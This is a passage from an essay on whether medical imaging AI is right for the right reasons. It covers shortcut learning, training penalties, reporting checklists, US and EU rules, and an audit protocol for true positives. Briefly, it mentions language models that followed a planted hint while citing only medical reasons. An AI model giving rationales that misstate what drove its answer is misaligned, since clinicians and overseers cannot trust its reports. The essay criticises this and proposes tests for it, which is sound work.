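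Vandenburgh notes that reading clocks is a good method that met with bad luck, whereas the detector's method itself depends on luck, which will affect other patients. He therefore thinks some models are more like a court case in which the only evidence against a bus company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. The company is probably responsible for the crash, but the figure gives no information about this particular crash. A pneumonia model that scores patients by their hospital relies on the same kind of evidence.

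The clock comparison fits best when a mammography product flags a woman because of an old scar and she happens to have cancer elsewhere. It fits badly when the model used the lesion and only the heat map was wrong, as with the retinal scan and LIME. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats correct actions with incorrect explanations as a form of luck, but a wrong explanation is not enough to show that the action was lucky, because a competent classifier can have a bad heat map, just as a good chess player can describe a move badly.

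Schmidt, Putora and Fijten argue in *The epistemic cost of opacity* (2025) that doctors who rely on an opaque system in high-stakes cases don't know that its answers are true, even when they have evidence that it is reliable, because from the doctors' point of view the answers could easily be false. This standard for knowledge may be too strict, since it could also exclude much of what doctors learn from laboratory machines they don't understand.

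How much knowledge a doctor needs before acting is also debatable. Vandenburgh suggests that we need knowledge before we stop investigating or act on a belief. That standard is reasonable for removing a breast, but a high enough chance of cancer is sufficient reason to call a woman back for another scan.

### Are people held to a lower standard?

Human readers can also be right for the wrong reason. In the British mammography test, some recalled a breast with cancer because of the wrong spot. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They argue that demanding more transparency from machines than from doctors would be a double standard.

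They are right that nobody asks a radiologist to describe the activity of their brain cells. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors take responsibility for MRI results without fully understanding the scanners. Requiring doctors to be able to follow every calculation in a neural network would therefore be excessive.

The same argument doesn't excuse a misplaced mark, because researchers have scored human readers on location since the 1970s. Another reason to be stricter with software is practical, since copies of one product at 100 hospitals all have the same shortcut, whereas two radiologists have different training and habits, so one may catch the other's mistake.

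### When each side has the better case

| Use | Does the next step need a location? | Is the setting stable? | How good are the outcome data? | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting a dispatcher to a cardiac arrest | No | Fairly | Available soon | Proven accuracy |
| Choosing where to biopsy a breast | Yes | Fairly | Good for the tissue sampled | Accuracy by lesion |
| Offering an extra scan to women at high risk | Not at first | May change during follow-up | Available after years | Long follow-up and regular audits |
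| Moving a pneumothorax model from a ward to an emergency department | Yes, at least the side | No | None yet for the new patients | Evidence of what the model relies on, then a local test |

The accuracy-first view is most convincing in the first case. According to Amann and colleagues, an alert from the Copenhagen system only requires the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. A false alarm therefore causes only a short delay, whereas survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions. Reading an explanation could waste some of those minutes.

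In the last case, the old accuracy figure is a poor guide to the model's performance, because patients arriving at the emergency department usually won't have a chest drain yet. Knowing that the model relies on drains would be enough to keep it out of the department before missed diagnoses revealed the problem.

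## What can developers, journals and regulators do about it?

A hospital that discovers its pneumothorax model relies on chest drains can keep the model out of the emergency department, but it still needs a model that works there. The developer could try to train one that ignores drains. Journals and regulators mostly don't ask for evidence about the explanations that accompany correct diagnoses, and doing so could make such problems harder to miss.

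### Penalising wrong reasons during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a training loss that rises not only when the model's answers are wrong but also when the model is sensitive to parts of the input that an expert has marked as irrelevant:

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* runs over the images, *k* over the possible answers and *j* over the pixels.

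- The first term is the usual error. *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer *k*. The term grows as the correct answer gets less probability.
- The second term is the penalty for wrong reasons. *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if the expert has marked pixel *j* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that pixel changed slightly.
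- The third term keeps the model's parameters, θᵢ, small. This is a standard precaution against fitting the training images too closely.

In the earlier example where a white patch and a scanner tag always appeared together, every model with the score *wp* + (1 − *w*)*m* fitted the labels equally well. The sensitivity of that score to the tag is 1 − *w*. A simplified penalty equal to the square of this sensitivity would be 0.64 for the model with *w* = 0.2, 0.01 for the model with *w* = 0.9, and zero for a model that ignored the tag. Training with this penalty would favour the model that ignored the tag.

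Developers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by checking accuracy on the tuning images, but those images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the model did no better than random guessing.

They tried the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% when there were no squares. With the penalty for relying on the squares, accuracy returned to normal.

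Their biological test was very artificial. They joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours so that the species of the flower always matched the diagnosis. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with the penalty was almost equally accurate with and without them.

The expert doesn't have to mark every image. On a set of tiny colour pictures, 50 marked examples (0.2% of the data) were enough to make the network switch to another rule, provided that every training batch included some of them. When nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalised for relying on whatever the earlier ones relied on most, and having an expert choose among them. On the digits, the second model had already stopped relying on the squares, but some later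 ones used them again.

The penalty can miss a classifier's reliance on the marker, just as a gradient map can. For the invented classifier with the score max(*p*, *m*), the penalty would be zero in any patient whose white patch was stronger than the portable machine's marker.

### Better heat maps without better models

Results on real X-rays are less encouraging. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, created two tasks, each with a deliberate shortcut. In the first, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was the source of the image. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from a Spanish collection and 10% from the NIH, and the test images reversed these shares. In the second, the condition was pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through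 the patient.

The group marked the relevant area of each image with a mask. For hearts, this was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, and for pneumonia it was the radiologists' boxes. They then compared ordinary training with several methods that discourage the network from using anything outside the mask. One of these, GradMask, closely resembles the penalty devised by Ross and colleagues. Another, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises the network if its internal values change. The simplest method trains only on shuffled images.

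| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap of map and mask | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap of map and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The overlap figures are intersection over union (IoU). The AUC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing because the test reversed the link the network had learned.

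The original penalty did not help on either task. ActDiff raised the pneumonia AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps overlapped the radiologists' boxes slightly less than before. GradMask gave the best pneumonia maps, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues compared all the networks they trained and found no clear relationship on X-rays between test performance and how well the maps matched the mask, but a strong one on simple artificial images.

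One likely reason is that shortcuts can also occur inside the mask. The results of Zech and colleagues suggest that a network may be able to identify the hospital from the lungs alone.

Viviano and colleagues may have tested the original penalty at too low a strength. They tried values up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, although the right value depends on the size of the images and the details of the code. The experiment also gave all the methods an unrealistic advantage, because the tuning images had the same reversed link as the test images, and a developer who had such images would already know about the shortcut. When there was no shortcut to remove, ActDiff cut the AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63.

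A developer who retrains a model to ignore chest drains should judge the retrained model by its sensitivity in patients without drains. A heat map that now highlights the lung instead of the drain is weak evidence that the retraining worked.

### Making the location part of the answer

Developers can also train the model to mark the location as well as give the diagnosis, using a loss that covers both. This seems to improve the marks, judging by the results of Arun and colleagues and the New Delhi group.

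Marking a lesion on an image doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis depends on the marked area. One branch of a network could find the lesion and draw the box while another bases the diagnosis on the scanner tag. Developers can reduce this risk by calculating the diagnosis only from the regions the system marks, as some mammography products do. Even then, a region's score may draw on features from the rest of the image, so hiding the lesion to see whether the answer changes is still a useful test.

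Few developers have built explanations into their models. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 305 (82%) relied on explanations added after training, and only 21 (6%) used a model designed to be understandable by itself. Nine of those 21 built medical structure into a neural network. Some of these networks included features such as the shape or margin of a lung nodule in their normal output.

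Developers of report-writing models have recently begun to produce grounded reports, in which each finding comes with a box marking its location on the image. If the model writes that there is a patchy white area in the right lower lung, a radiologist can look inside the box and see whether it is there. Researchers can also count how many boxes are on the wrong side or over normal lung.

A grounded report can still misstate what the model used. The model might take "pneumonia" from the referral note, write a suitable sentence and then draw a believable box on the image. Testers can cover the boxed area and run the model again. If the sentence depended on that area, it should disappear. Rewarding only the final answer during training may also weaken a model's reliance on the image.

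### What reporting checklists leave out

Some journals require authors to submit a completed reporting checklist with their manuscript, according to *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology*. A small change to a widely used checklist could therefore affect many studies.

CLAIM, first published in 2020, is the best-known checklist for imaging AI. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti updated it to 44 items in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2024), with the help of a 72-member panel. Under item 31, authors who use an explanation method should describe it, give its settings and report how they validated it in their own study. This is useful, but the item sets no standard for validation. Authors could probably satisfy it by reporting that a radiologist found the maps sensible, which checks plausibility.

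Item 39 covers failure analysis, but only for incorrect results. A true positive with a heat map that highlights the shoulder is a correct result, so authors can complete the item without examining such a case. The panel included Vasantha Venugopal, who was lead author on the paper that defined explainability failures, but the checklist has no item for counting them.

*Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap, since its checklist for classification studies includes a failure analysis that covers only incorrect predictions. Another item calls for explainability methods "to demonstrate a reasonable and/or new explanation". This wording could do some harm, because authors can comply by printing only the few maps that look reasonable.

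*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets minimum criteria for reporting how accurate a diagnostic system is. Kline and colleagues describe TRIPOD-AI as covering predictive models in general. A complete accuracy report is valuable, but it would have made the model that read the scanner tag look excellent.

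Authors often skip items already on reporting checklists. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) pooled assessments of 421 studies against the 2020 version. The typical study met 68% of the items that applied to it. The items on explanation methods and their validation and on failure analysis were each missing from at least half of the studies. These figures are somewhat high because the review counted partly reported items as reported. In *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, the average study scored 19.8 out of 38 on the methods part of CLAIM.

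In a review by Fotopoulos and colleagues, 193 of 371 cancer-imaging studies (52%) reported some validation of their explanations. Most of these relied at least partly on expert or user opinion. Only ten relied mainly on quantitative measures, and most of those measures assessed the model's predictions instead of its explanations. Validation was more common for mammography (77%) and ultrasound (72%) than for CT (45%) and MRI (43%). Only 65 studies shared any code, so other researchers would find it hard to test the rest.

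*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* argues that explanations are subjective and cannot be checked against an objective standard. This is a fair criticism of many written rationales, but much less so of a box that should contain a biopsy-confirmed tumour. Journals could start with such cases by extending the failure-analysis item to correct positive results. Authors would report how many of these results they checked and how many had explanations that did not support the diagnosis.

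### How US rules treat marks and alerts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates image-reading software according to what it does for the radiologist. For detection software, which marks suspicious areas, FDA guidance advises developers to define when a mark counts as on the lesion and to include location when scoring performance. A mark in the wrong place can therefore lower the product's measured performance.

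Triage software alerts a clinician to an urgent scan so that someone reads it sooner. Under the US definition, the software doesn't mark or highlight a location in the original image. Developers test it mainly on whether it flags the right cases and how quickly. This is reasonable for a tool that only reorders a queue, and the software can't mislead anyone with a misplaced mark. But if a chest drain triggers a correct pneumothorax alert, the alert counts as a success, and neither the test nor the radiologist will reveal that the drain triggered it.

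A separate US rule exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images isn't exempt, and the FDA's January 2026 revision of its guidance on the rule didn't change that.

The exemption matters more for language models that work from a patient's written record. Its condition that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation doesn't in itself require a developer to show that the recommendation depended on the stated basis. A developer could argue that a written rationale meets the condition, but the models that followed a planted hint and then gave only medical reasons also supplied a rationale that a doctor could review.

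Approved products have also had little clinical testing. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of more than 900 AI devices with FDA marketing approval, 717 of them for radiology. The review found evidence of prospective testing for only 33 of the radiology devices.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI software for cancer diagnosis as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for a hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must also describe any ability it has to provide information that helps explain its output. A developer could probably meet this requirement by describing the heat map and how to read it, since Article 13 includes no test of whether the map is right.

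Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III. Most diagnostic imaging software falls outside it, because such software usually counts as high-risk as a medical device rather than through Annex III. The list does include systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients, so the right could cover a system like the one in Copenhagen. Even then, the explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but need not show what the system's score depended on.

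Under the 2024 text, Article 86 and the Article 13 duties on listed systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Article 13 duties on medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Article 13 duties to 2 December 2027 for listed systems and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Article 13 does not yet apply to makers of diagnostic imaging devices under either timetable. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly.

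Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, write that regulators increasingly expect transparency, documentation and human oversight. They do, but none of the US and EU provisions described here specifically requires a developer to test whether an added heat map or written rationale supports the diagnosis. The FDA's approach to marks comes closest. General device law requires evidence for a manufacturer's claims, though, so a heat map sold as a way of finding lesions would need evidence that it helps find them.

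### A protocol for auditing true positives

A developer or hospital can run the audit below before any rule requires it. It combines the two tests of Venugopal and colleagues with a check on what the model used to reach its diagnosis.

The number of true positives to examine depends on the question. These figures are for 95% confidence:

| Aim | True positives needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate an EFR of about 10% to within 5 points | 139 |
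| Estimate an EFR of about 10% to within 3 points | 385 |
| Rule out an EFR of 5% or more, if the audit finds no failures | 59 |
| Rule out an EFR of 2% or more, if the audit finds no failures | 149 |

If the system's sensitivity is 80%, getting 139 true positives takes about 174 patients with the disease.

1. **Fix the rules first.** Before looking at any results, record the software version, the threshold, the settings of the explanation method and the rule for when a mark counts as correct.
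2. **Choose the cases.** Take consecutive patients if possible. Subtle lesions need a large enough sample of their own, because failures are probably concentrated there, but the overall figure must then reflect how common they are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 true positives are obvious and 100 are subtle. The audit finds 3 failures in 150 obvious cases and 30 in all 100 subtle ones. Simply pooling the cases gives an EFR of 13%, but the correct estimate is (900 × 2% + 30) ÷ 1,000, or 4.8%.
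3. **Outline the abnormalities.** At least two radiologists should do this without seeing the system's output. Drukker and colleagues recommend settling differences by consensus or arbitration, and note that some variation is unavoidable when people draw the boxes.
4. **Review the mismatches.** Two experts independently judge every explanation that misses the outline, with some heat maps from other patients mixed in as decoys. An expert who accepts an explanation should write down the medical link, so that others can dispute it.
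5. **Test what the model used.** Hide the lesion in every true positive, including those with a correct mark, and compare the effect with that of hiding other areas of the same size. For a language model, swap the image, plant a hint and delete the cited facts together.
6. **Report the counts as well as the ratio.** An invented report might read: "Of 200 patients with the disease, the system flagged 160. Its mark was on the lesion in 120. Reviewers accepted 12 of the other 40 explanations and rejected 28, giving an EFR of 17.5% (95% confidence interval 12% to 24%). Justified detections were 132 of 200. In 15 of the 120 cases with a correct mark, the answer stayed the same after we hid the lesion." The report should also give the reviewers' agreement, the results for the decoys and the number of false positives.
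7. **Repeat the audit after retraining.** A new version with the same AUC may rely on different features.

The auditors also need to decide in advance which errors in written rationales count as failures. Naming the wrong breast should count, but leaving out an unlikely alternative diagnosis probably shouldn't. The auditors can record smaller errors separately so that readers who prefer a stricter definition can recalculate the ratio.
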